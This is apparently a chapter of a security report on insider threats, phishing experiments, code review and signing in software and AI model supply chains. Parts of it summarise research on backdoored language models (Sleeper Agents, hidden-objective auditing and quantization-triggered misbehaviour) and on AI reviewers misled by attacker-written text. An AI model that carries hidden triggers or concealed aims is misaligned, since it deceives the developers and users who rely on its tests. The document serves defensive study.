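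The criminals wanted the details so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest, and estimated that repayments and repairs would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

Coinbase said that in the months before the extortion email of 11 May, its monitoring had caught individual staff looking at records without a business need, and that it had dismissed them. Reuters later reported that in January 2025 an India-based employee of TaskUs, a US outsourcing firm, had been caught photographing her screen with a phone. Coinbase found some of the insiders quite early, but it appears to have learned that they belonged to one campaign only when it received the email. Software that monitors file transfers would not detect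 a photograph. Limiting how many customers' records each agent could open in a day would have reduced the loss however the agents copied them.

The bribed agents were useful for the information they could read. They could not change software, and they earned far less than the engineers whom companies usually regard as the main insider risk. AI companies and model registries have staff in similar positions, some of whom may be able to reset a customer's login. An attacker who wants a publisher's account might find it simpler to bribe one of them than to spend two weeks deceiving the publisher, as the axios attackers did.

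### Why public cases undercount insiders

An insider case becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, recognises it as deliberate, identifies the person and talks about it. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, and the public heard about it two months later because of rumours. xAI had little choice but to speak publicly, because anyone on X could see what Grok was writing. A company that finds the culprit privately will often prefer to dismiss them and say nothing, since disclosure is embarrassing and may lead to a lawsuit.

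Theft is easier to recognise than sabotage. Copying leaves records of files going somewhere they should not, and the thief usually has to use the material, which can expose the theft. Ding had to show his start-up to investors, and Google heard about it. Sabotage can happen entirely inside the company and look like ordinary failure, since training runs crash and new models score worse than expected for many innocent reasons. An engineer who slightly corrupts the data or misconfigures a test can call it a mistake, and a colleague will probably believe it.

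The law adds to the imbalance. Stealing trade secrets is an established federal crime in the United States, and a prosecution puts an indictment, evidence and eventually a verdict on the public record. Damaging a computer system can also be a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that a bad line of code was intentional. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and a suspected link to a foreign government makes a case more attractive to them. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of which nationalities or backgrounds produce insiders. In Ding's case, the judge found that the suspected link had not been proved.

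Companies that base their defences on these cases are therefore likely to focus their insider-threat programmes too heavily on stopping data from leaving. Software that scans outgoing files won't catch an employee who changes a training script or prompt but takes no data.

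## Experiments on phishing: training, AI-written messages and security keys

Incident reports describe attacks that worked. In an experiment, researchers also count the people who ignored the message, so they can estimate how often a deception succeeds and whether a defence makes any difference. Most of these experiments use email, and the defence they test most often is training.

### Two large trials of training

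Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page that explains the mistake. This method is called embedded training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested it on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

The employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The centre assigned them at random to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked saw training, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

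Trained employees had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. The least convincing of the ten emails fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients and the most convincing fooled 30.8 per cent. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once. People who had just taken a compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as people who had gone more than a year without it.

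In an earlier trial, employees assigned to training did worse than those who were not. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the trial, run with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, and a random half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times (on about 6.1 per cent of emails), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2 per cent). The half assigned to training also took more dangerous steps, such as entering a password (2,730 against 2,155).

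Training does so little partly because most people barely read it. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, which may explain why laboratory results look so much better. Embedded training also reaches only people who click, about a tenth of recipients in a typical campaign, so it misses many who click on a later email.

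Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click afterwards. The exercise may have helped, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Each additional static-page session an employee completed was associated with a higher risk of clicking again. This is weak evidence of harm, because only people who click repeatedly can complete several sessions.

The increase that Lain and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, because the company assigned the training at random. They suspect that the training gave staff a false sense of security. In a questionnaire with 151 complete replies, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The explanation is plausible but rests on few answers. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found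 that training did help slightly, but according to Ho and colleagues, it helped no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they failed future tests.

Warnings attached to the suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times. Longer warnings that gave reasons were not significantly better than short ones. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the company put warnings only on its simulated emails, and staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

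### Employees as an alarm

The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Reports were right 68 per cent of the time. An automatic check dealt with most of them, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for the IT department. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months.

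This works because many people receive the same message and only one of them has to report it. A message sent to a single maintainer has no other recipients who could report it, and at the rates Lain and colleagues give, it would go unreported at least three times in four. Reporting therefore protects a registry or a large AI company against mass phishing, but does much less for two volunteers who run a popular library.

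### Personalised emails written by AI

Attackers once had to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and researching a few people by hand. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024) described a tool that automated both the research and the writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report results for 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). The click rate was 12 per cent in the control group, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for the AI's emails and 56 per cent for AI emails with some human help. Each group had about 25 people, so one click changed its rate by about four percentage points, and the experiment could not show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts.

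A much larger trial followed. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Starting from nothing but an email address, their system searched the web, wrote a short profile of each person and composed a message to match. About 10 per cent of recipients clicked on these messages. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7 per cent when an AI had written them and 4.1 per cent when a person had. A senior researcher, allowed seven minutes per target, wrote personal emails to 100 employees, and 24.2 per cent clicked. (With so few people, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 16 to 33 per cent.)

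Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their groups were not fully comparable. Most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and such people clicked less. About 600 employees with public information also received generic emails, and their average click rate was about 6 per cent. Among people with public information, personalisation therefore less than doubled the click rate.

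Cost may matter more to attackers than the click rate. The system produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or three cents each. The researchers ran small models on their own hardware, since an attacker might avoid commercial services to escape notice. These models were far weaker than the best of late 2026, and staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which suggests that the 10 per cent click rate is too low for a capable attacker today. The researchers had set the university's spam filter to let the messages through during the trial. When they tested the filter, it flagged one of 3,949 messages.

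The employees with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personalised email, at 6.3 per cent against more than 12 per cent for the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI used long profiles more vaguely, but the differences they measured were small. Emails reused about 17 per cent of the words in a long profile and 18 per cent of those in a shorter one. Prominent academics may also receive more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them. Maintainers have long public records too, but this result offers them little reassurance, because a human attacker who spends days on one target can pick out the details that matter.

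The two experiments produced figures of 54 and 10 per cent for broadly the same kind of attack, so neither figure can be applied to another organisation. In both, personal messages worked better. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) offers one reason. Participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it.

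### Cloned voices and faked video

The attackers who deceived Saayman and the Mastra employee used calls. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) played 4,100 American adults recordings of scam calls or showed them transcripts. Overall, 16.5 per cent said they would or might do what the caller asked. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives 36.1 per cent for the most effective version, which used the cloned voice of a relative in trouble. Calls posing as account support, the type closest to an attack on a maintainer's login, were the least effective. How persuasive the caller seemed was a better predictor of compliance than whether the voice sounded human.

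These are survey answers, and they count people who were unsure. On a real call, the victim has less time to think and the caller can adapt. An older experiment, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), came closer to that situation. Volunteers played a company secretary who held passwords and other secrets, and an AI system phoned them three times. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes the rate at which the system extracted information as substantial. However, the secrets belonged to a fictional company, so the volunteers had little reason to guard them.

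Listening carefully is a poor defence against AI voice scams. Bhatti and colleagues asked 22 people to sort 16 scam recordings into human and AI voices. The participants were right 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That sample is too small to show that people do worse than chance, but *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people and also found frequent mistakes. Median accuracy was about 67 per cent for most participants and 72 per cent for those who called themselves IT experts, so technical skill helps only a little. Participants misjudged genuine recordings more often than most kinds of fake, and people who distrust every voice will also hang up on real colleagues.

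*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that participants accepted more than a quarter of manipulated videos as real and rejected about 12 per cent of genuine ones. They knew to look for fakes, but people joining a work call normally aren't looking for them. None of these experiments staged a group call with several apparent colleagues, as the axios attackers did.

Heiding and colleagues calculate that a scammer who paid human callers American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one who used certain AI voices would earn $1 to $3. This difference matters for scams that take small sums from many people. Access to a package with millions of downloads is worth far more, and the axios group spent two weeks on one man. For such a group, the main benefit of cheap synthetic voices is being able to approach many maintainers at once.

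### Why a security key does not work on a fake site

If people can't reliably recognise a fake, it helps to have a login that doesn't depend on their judgement. Security keys and passkeys provide one through a standard called WebAuthn.

1. When a developer registers a security key with a website, the device creates a new pair of keys for that site's address. The private key stays on the device and the site stores the public one.
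2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, a random value that it has never used before.
3. The browser checks the address of the page that is actually open and passes it to the device with the challenge.
4. The device looks for a private key that belongs to this address. If it has one, the developer touches the device, which signs the challenge and the address together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

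In simplified form, a security key responds to challenge c at address a with the signature s = Sign(private key for a, (a, c)). Suppose an attacker builds a perfect copy of a registry's login page at address b. The attacker can fetch a fresh challenge from the real registry and relay it to the victim, but the victim's browser reports address b to the device, which has no private key for b. Even if the device did sign, the signature would cover b, and the real registry would reject it. A victim who is fooled by the page can still reveal a password, but not a valid signature.

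A one-time code, like the one Junon typed in, has no such protection, because six digits contain no address.

A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. Many services copy it between the owner's devices, which makes losing a phone less of a problem, but the account used for copying then needs strong protection too. A password manager alone gives weaker protection. It fills in a password only at the right address, but a determined user can still copy the password into a fake site by hand.

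### Evidence from real attacks

Google published an early comparison of login checks. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues) studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) summarised how many attacks each check stopped.

| Extra check at login | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
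|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's device | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Thomas and Moscicki give no such percentages for security keys, but they report that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. They do not say how many such users there were, and people who bought a security key in 2019 were probably more careful than most. The finding also does not cover accounts that accept a code as well as a key, where a fake page can claim that the key has failed and ask for the code.

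In July 2025, attackers emailed people who publish software on PyPI and directed them to a copy of the site whose address differed by one letter. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Phishing Campaign* that the copy relayed one-time codes to the real site as victims typed them. The attackers took over four accounts and published malicious versions of a popular package, num2words. Fiedler says that WebAuthn stopped the attack where people used it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025) explains that a WebAuthn device would not respond on the wrong site.

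Four accounts are too few for a meaningful percentage, and neither source reports how many security key owners visited the fake page. The argument for keys rests mostly on how they work, and the field evidence is consistent with it. That argument is stronger than the one for training, which sounds sensible but showed almost no benefit in large trials. Ho and colleagues conclude that organisations would probably get more for their money from hardware keys and password managers.

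### What malware can take after login

A security key protects the login itself. After that, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a secret string that keeps the user logged in, and anyone who copies the cookie can act as that user until it expires. PyPI thinks the 2025 attackers may have captured some cookies along with the codes. A key prevents this on a fake site because the login never succeeds, but malware on the developer's own computer can wait for a genuine login and then copy the cookie or use the open browser.

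Publishing tokens have the same weakness, since a program that uploads with one never logs in. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers used a stolen token in March to publish LiteLLM and Telnyx releases that collected credentials from the machines that installed them, so one theft could lead to many more.

Three other controls address this problem. The experiments above did not test them, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on what happened in real attacks.

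Short-lived tokens have had the most exposure to attackers. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in an old log or backup. After one theft of long-lived tokens, PyPI invalidated all the affected tokens and saw no sign that the thieves had used them on PyPI. With short-lived tokens, safety would have depended less on how quickly PyPI acted. Expiry doesn't help when the attacker is still on the machine and can take the next token, as in the TanStack case.

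A separate signing machine that nobody uses for email, calls or browsing keeps the signing key away from a trojan like the one Saayman installed. But it will still sign whatever an authorised account sends it, so it would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM. A separate machine is worth having only if it also checks that the right people approved the exact files it is signing.

The third control is to require a fresh touch of a security key for every release. This would stop an attacker with a stolen session from publishing while the owner was asleep. If npm had required a touch for each package, the Mastra attackers would have needed more than a hundred touches. But an ordinary security key has no screen, so malware can wait until the owner is about to publish a genuine release, swap in its own file and let the owner approve it. A device that displayed the file's hash would help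 if the owner compared it with a hash from another computer. It would be simpler to have a colleague confirm the release on their own machine, which would also force the attacker to compromise two people's computers. In either case, the registry has to enforce the rule for every upload, because an attacker who steals a token that can skip it, as Mastra's could, can publish without anyone's approval.

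### From ordinary staff to a few maintainers

The trials measured whether ordinary employees click on links. They did not directly test whether people would install a program, as Saayman did, or share authority with someone they had worked with for months, as Collin did. *DevPhish* (2024) lists six ways attackers target software developers, and stealing a login is only one. Others include persuading developers to install malware, proposing malicious code changes and becoming a maintainer.

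Maintainers may be harder to fool than hospital or logistics staff. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to software companies. In their trial, office workers who used computers every day reported 22 per cent of the simulated emails, roughly twice the rate of people who rarely used computers, but both groups fell for the emails about equally often.

Attackers who choose their targets also keep trying. Thomas and Moscicki describe criminals who offered to break into a single account for about $750 and kept trying for more than a month if the first message failed. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7 per cent of employees had clicked after one phishing email, and 56 per cent had clicked at least once after eight. A patient group's chance of eventually deceiving a particular maintainer is therefore probably well above the success rate of any single message.

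This affects how much multi-party approval can protect a release. If an attacker's chance of deceiving each of five approvers is 24 per cent, the click rate for the researcher's handwritten emails, instead of the 5 per cent in the earlier calculation, the chance of getting two approvals rises from 2.3 to 35 per cent, and of getting three from 0.12 to 9 per cent. Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than approving a bad release, so these figures exaggerate the risk from one email, though perhaps not the risk from months of effort. They also assume that approvers don't influence each other, which the trials could not test because every recipient decided alone.

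## Experiments on review: whether approvers notice malicious code and models

Two-person approval helps against a bad change only if at least one of the two people notices it. In code review, the most familiar kind of approval in software, a colleague reads a developer's proposed change before it enters the project.

### Reviewers with and without a security prompt

For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 people, of whom 71 per cent had at least three years' professional experience and 65 per cent said they reviewed code daily. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hash function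 with well-known weaknesses.

One group received only general instructions. The researchers told the other three groups to look for security problems, and also gave two of them a checklist each. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the planted flaws.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
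| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction raised the share found across both flaws from 12 to 54 per cent, an increase of about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues say that it made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists had no statistically significant further effect.

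Unprompted participants who missed a flaw often said they had been thinking about something else, such as the code's readability, or that they lacked the knowledge. Three said finding the weak hash was not their job, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". That assumption is dangerous under multi-party approval because each approver can assume the others are checking security.

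The experiment didn't test pairs of reviewers, but its results give a rough estimate of how pairs would perform. If two reviewers each find a flaw independently with probability d, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − d)². Adding a second unprompted reviewer would raise detection of the weak hash from 21 to 38 per cent, and of the logged password from 3 to 6 per cent. A single prompted reviewer is more likely to find either flaw than an unprompted pair. It would take about four unprompted reviewers to match that person on the hash and about twenty on the password, although the second number is very uncertain because only one unprompted participant found that flaw. Colleagues tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a real second reviewer probably adds less than this estimate.

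These results suggest that the 5 per cent chance per approver used in the earlier threshold calculations is too low for insiders. Even prompted reviewers missed between 32 and 54 per cent of these flaws, which were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise. An insider whose change was as hard to spot would get past an approver far more often than the calculations assumed.

In the same study, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither association was statistically significant for the weak hash. The researchers did not assign review time or interruptions, so more careful people may have taken longer. Still, hurry seems unlikely to improve review, and LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule during an unusually busy week in October 2026.

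### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them they were in an experiment. From anonymous email accounts, they sent the maintainers small patches, or proposed changes. Each patch was meant to look like a minor fix but introduce a serious memory error. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

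In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu claimed to have shown that a malicious contributor could do this in practice. A leading security conference accepted the paper for 2021. When other researchers and developers objected, Wu and Lu explained their safeguards in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020). They said that once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw and offered a correct version. This account gives the impression that maintainers had approved three bad patches.

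The patch-by-patch description in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) is quite different. The researchers had sent five patches from the two email accounts. One was a real fix, unrelated to the study, that they accidentally sent from the wrong address. Another, which the paper used as one of its three examples, turned out to be correct, and the maintainers merged it. The other three each contained a planted flaw, and the maintainers merged none of them.

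For one of those three, the reviewers remembered an almost identical patch from 2019, which the project had accepted and then reverted because it caused the same kind of error. For each of the other two, the reviewer missed the planted flaw but objected to something else in the patch.

Three patches are far too few to give a detection rate, but they show that an experienced reviewer can read a change closely enough to find one fault and still miss the deliberate one. The researchers stopped at the first objection, so the experiment doesn't show that a malicious patch would have been accepted. A real attacker would probably have fixed what the reviewer complained about and resubmitted the patch with the hidden flaw intact. The 2019 patch is arguably better evidence for the paper's claim than anything the researchers submitted, because the project accepted it.

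Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April. They wrote that they had experimented on the kernel community without its consent and wasted its time, and that they did not want others to copy their method. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) describes some of the extra work this caused the community. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reviewed all known kernel changes that the project had previously accepted from Wu and Lu.

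The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) says the researchers did not ask permission because they expected that maintainers would then "be on the lookout". This was a reasonable concern about measurement, and the experiment by Braz and colleagues confirms that a warning changes what reviewers find. But a project's leaders could agree to receive test patches at unannounced times over a year, with an insider ready to block them. Companies already run simulated phishing campaigns in a similar way.

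The withdrawn paper also contains a larger set of figures, which Wu and Lu gathered without deceiving anyone. They collected memory errors of one type that had been either blocked or merged, using the kernel's records from January 2015 to August 2020. Reviewers had blocked 57 per cent of these errors overall and 19 per cent of those that depend on several operations running at the same time. Wu and Lu regard these rates as upper limits, because some merged errors remain undiscovered. The figures describe mistakes in general, but an attacker could choose the kinds of error that reviewers catch least often.

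### Trusting the author instead of reading the change

Large projects can't review every change at every level. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, explained this to Wu in an email reproduced in the university's disclosure. He accepts collected changes from trusted developers and wrote that "we don't review their contributions because we trust that they did". He added that he trusts them to come back and fix any mistakes they make, rather than to make none.

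That is a sensible way to guard against mistakes in a project with some 4,000 contributors a year, but it offers no protection against someone like Jia Tan in the XZ Utils case, who built up trust in order to misuse it. Neither Braz and colleagues nor Wu and Lu measured how much more readily reviewers accept a flaw from a respected colleague. A simple experiment could measure this by showing reviewers the same change under different authors' names.

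Attackers can also fake a reputation. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 critical projects on GitHub and found that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9 per cent of them. It demonstrated ways to make a profile look more trustworthy, including taking credit for other people's past work. Years of activity on a contributor's profile are therefore weak evidence that an approver can trust the contributor.

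### Automatic checks for backdoors in code

Unlike human reviewers, automated tools don't get tired or defer to senior colleagues. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built a tool called Lily that looks for backdoors by running the software before and after a change.

1. Lily feeds the new version a large number of automatically generated inputs for ten minutes.
2. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.
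3. It compares this record with the new version's usual behaviour on a set of saved tests.
4. If the behaviour is unusual, Lily runs the same input on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version behaves differently.
5. It then points the reviewer to the changed lines most likely to be responsible, fewer than a dozen even when a release alters millions.

In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected 90 per cent of backdoors in single changes and 83 per cent in whole releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of safe changes and 4.3 per cent of safe releases. The figures for single changes come from 432 safe changes but only 13 backdoored ones.

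False alarms matter because malicious changes are rare. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a backdoor. Among 100,000 changes, Lily would catch nine of the ten backdoors and raise about 200 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 23 would be real. A project with 500 changes a month would see about one false alarm a month, which its maintainers could probably tolerate. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they would get 25 a month and might soon start dismissing them.

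Lily can only detect behaviour that its generated inputs trigger. Kokkonis and colleagues also consider attackers who obstruct the testing, much as Jia Tan did before releasing the XZ backdoor. A project should therefore treat any request to reduce automatic testing as a sensitive change.

Some projects now also use a language model to review each change. Lily's detection rates do not apply to these reviews, because Lily monitors what the program does, whereas a language model mostly reads text the attacker wrote, including the comments and the description of the change. The model's review can be useful, but it should not count as one of the required approvals. If two of three required approvals came from accounts running the same model, an attacker who deceived the model once would probably get both.

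### Why models are harder to approve than code

Approvers can't read a model's weights line by line, so they rely on test results, file scans and records of how the model was made. Each of these can show no problems even when the model has a backdoor.

File scanners look for code that would run when a program loads the model. They are worth using because attackers do hide malware in model files. But a backdoor in the weights changes only the numbers the model calculates with, so a scanner has no code to find. Lily's approach fails for a similar reason, since a model can give a sabotaged answer without making any unusual request to the operating system.

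Testing can reveal a hidden behaviour only if a test input triggers it. If a fraction r of test inputs trigger the behaviour, n tests will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker can make r smaller by tying the behaviour to a phrase that no tester would think of.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code normally but insert security flaws when the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it made some of them better at recognising the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

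Researchers have had more success when they can look inside a model. A follow-up by Anthropic found that a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to predict with high accuracy when one of these models was about to misbehave. However, the team had built the backdoors itself, and the classifier works when the trigger appears, not when someone is deciding whether to approve the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a concealed aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, did not discover it.

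Four teams is a small sample, and both studies used models that are now old. The result should still worry companies that use other people's models, because they often have the weights but not the training data, and with a commercial service they usually have neither. A developer's own approvers can get both, so they are better placed to find a backdoor than anyone further along the chain.

### The signed model and the model that runs

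Even a thorough test may examine a different file from the one people run. Many people run the compressed, or quantized, copies that Liu and Tsai studied, and no signature shows that such a copy came from the developer's original weights.

Reviewers can check a converted model by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files, but the files can differ even without tampering. Liu and Tsai converted the same weights with the same settings on two common types of processor, and the files differed in three of the four formats they tried. The difference came from how the software rounded certain calculations. One compiler setting removed it, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested.

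Until publishers adopt such a setting or record how they built their software, a mismatch proves little. Liu and Tsai therefore tried to distinguish tampering from rounding statistically. They could detect evenly spread changes that affected more than about 0.2 per cent of the model's weights. They missed a small, targeted edit, so they recommend an exact comparison instead.

For that, the converter would sign a list of everything that went into the copy, including the original weights, the settings and the software environment. It would also have to include the exact calibration file, a set of measurements showing which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recalculated this file from the same text, small differences in the result changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the converted model.

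Someone who doesn't have time to rebuild a whole model can check randomly chosen parts. If an attacker has altered one part in a thousand, about 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered part. If the attacker has altered one in a million, it takes about three million checks to have the same chance.

An exact match proves that the conversion was done honestly, but not that the original weights are safe. Liu and Tsai cite a paper, *Mind the Gap*, which describes an attack that exploits this limit. A malicious publisher can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but misbehave after an ordinary conversion. Rebuilding the compressed copy would reproduce the malicious file exactly. Developers who distribute compressed copies therefore need to run their safety tests on those copies as well as on the original.

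### AI assistants that install software

Developers increasingly let AI coding assistants choose and install packages. The assistant then makes a decision that a person used to make, and it could check a signature in seconds. Shan (2026) tested whether assistants do so in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*

Shan took six real research-software projects and made nine versions of each. Some versions included a signed release, a provenance attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels. Others had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, and one version had nothing added. An assistant then received a copy and a request to install it. Shan recorded which files it opened and which commands it ran, and ignored what it said about itself.

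Across 2,114 trials with six models, no assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation. In 16 trials the assistant opened one of the added files, sometimes only after installing the software. Assistants treated packages signed by the wrong issuer no differently, because none reached the step that would have revealed the wrong issuer. The most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, opened none of the files in 50 trials.

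The total of 2,114 trials is less impressive than it looks because 1,200 of them used a small model running on a laptop, which usually finished in two steps without exploring the project. The assistants also had no internet connection, so most installations failed and the assistants could not check a public transparency log. Shan used one fixed prompt for each way of running the assistant and did not test the effect of a user asking for verification. That would be a useful next experiment, since a prompt helped human reviewers.

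Half of the main trials required approval before each command. A script granted all 4,498 requests, so the study did not test how a careful person would have responded. Having to ask for approval did not make the assistants check more often. They opened one of the files before deciding in three of 960 trials with the approval step and in six of 960 without it.

Detection of outright attacks has also been inconsistent. According to Shan, Bagmar and Saraf tested seven models in July 2026 and found that success depended on both the model and the program running it. No combination detected when it was installing a version with known vulnerabilities.

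Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should verify packages itself. This seems right, because a program that refuses to install anything with a missing or wrong signature does so whether or not the model checks, and text in the package cannot override the rule.

### What to ask an approver to confirm

Asking approvers whether a model is safe or a change looks good encourages them to guess. Approval forms should instead contain questions that a person can answer, and programs should do the exact comparisons.

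| Decision | Question for the approver | Check for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Could this expose a secret, or add access or a dependency that the task doesn't need? | Does the new version behave in ways the old one did not? |
| Package release | Did we plan this release, and has the colleague who started it confirmed that by another channel? | Do the source address, pipeline and publisher match those we expect? |
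| Model release | Who chose and ran the tests, and were any of them independent of the training team? | Is the file we are about to publish the exact file that we tested? |
| Compressed copy | Did we repeat the safety tests on this copy? | Does a second team's conversion produce the same file? |

The question about a planned release would have exposed the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM if the account's owner had answered it, rather than someone who had stolen the account.

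A company should keep the security question for changes to the release pipeline, the approval rules, the dependencies and the training code, where a malicious edit would do the most damage. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, each person saw the prompt once, and reviewers who see it on every change for a year may stop reading it.

Two approvers should rely on different evidence, not the same test report. For a model release, one could confirm the training record while the other runs new tests that the training team has not seen. They would still miss a well-hidden backdoor, but an insider would have to falsify two kinds of evidence. Either approver also needs to be able to answer "I could not check this" and have the release wait, because otherwise the form will record a check that nobody did.

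## Measurements and interviews: how widely signing and approval rules are used

Researchers can easily count signatures because registries publish them. Figures on how many users check a signature before running the file are sparse, because users do this on their own machines, where outsiders rarely see it. The attacks these checks stop are even harder to count, since a blocked attacker may leave no trace. The best evidence on prevention comes from replaying past attacks to see which ones a rule would have caught.

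### Signed packages and models

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, examined records from 2015 to 2023. They kept packages with at least five versions and Hugging Face models with at least five commits (recorded changes). They took a random sample of packages from Maven Central, the main registry for Java software.

| Registry | Packages examined | Position on signing | Files or changes signed in 2023 | Signatures valid in 2023 |
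|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 49,959 | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 91,719 | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 205,513 | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 128,338 | Optional, no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Requiring signatures produced a lot of them, but many were faulty. Multiplying the two percentages for Maven Central gives about 71 per cent of files with a valid signature. Problems with public keys caused over 99 per cent of the failures there and on PyPI. Typically the key had expired, its owner had revoked it, or nobody could find it. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired by the time they checked, so some of these signatures were valid when the file came out. But among Maven files with an expired key, 16.8 per cent were signed after the key's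 expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

Docker's tool checks each signature when creating it, which probably explains the perfect score. The score also reflects a limit of the method, because on Docker Hub the researchers could see only whether a signature existed.

Signing on PyPI fell after the registry stopped encouraging it in March 2018. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a redesign in September 2019 showed users more about where images came from. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 had no discernible effect on signing in any of the four registries. Outside Maven Central, a package that had signed once was about 40 times as likely as an average package to sign again. Developers choose their registries, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment, but the gap between 97 per cent and 1 per cent is hard to explain without Maven's signing requirement.

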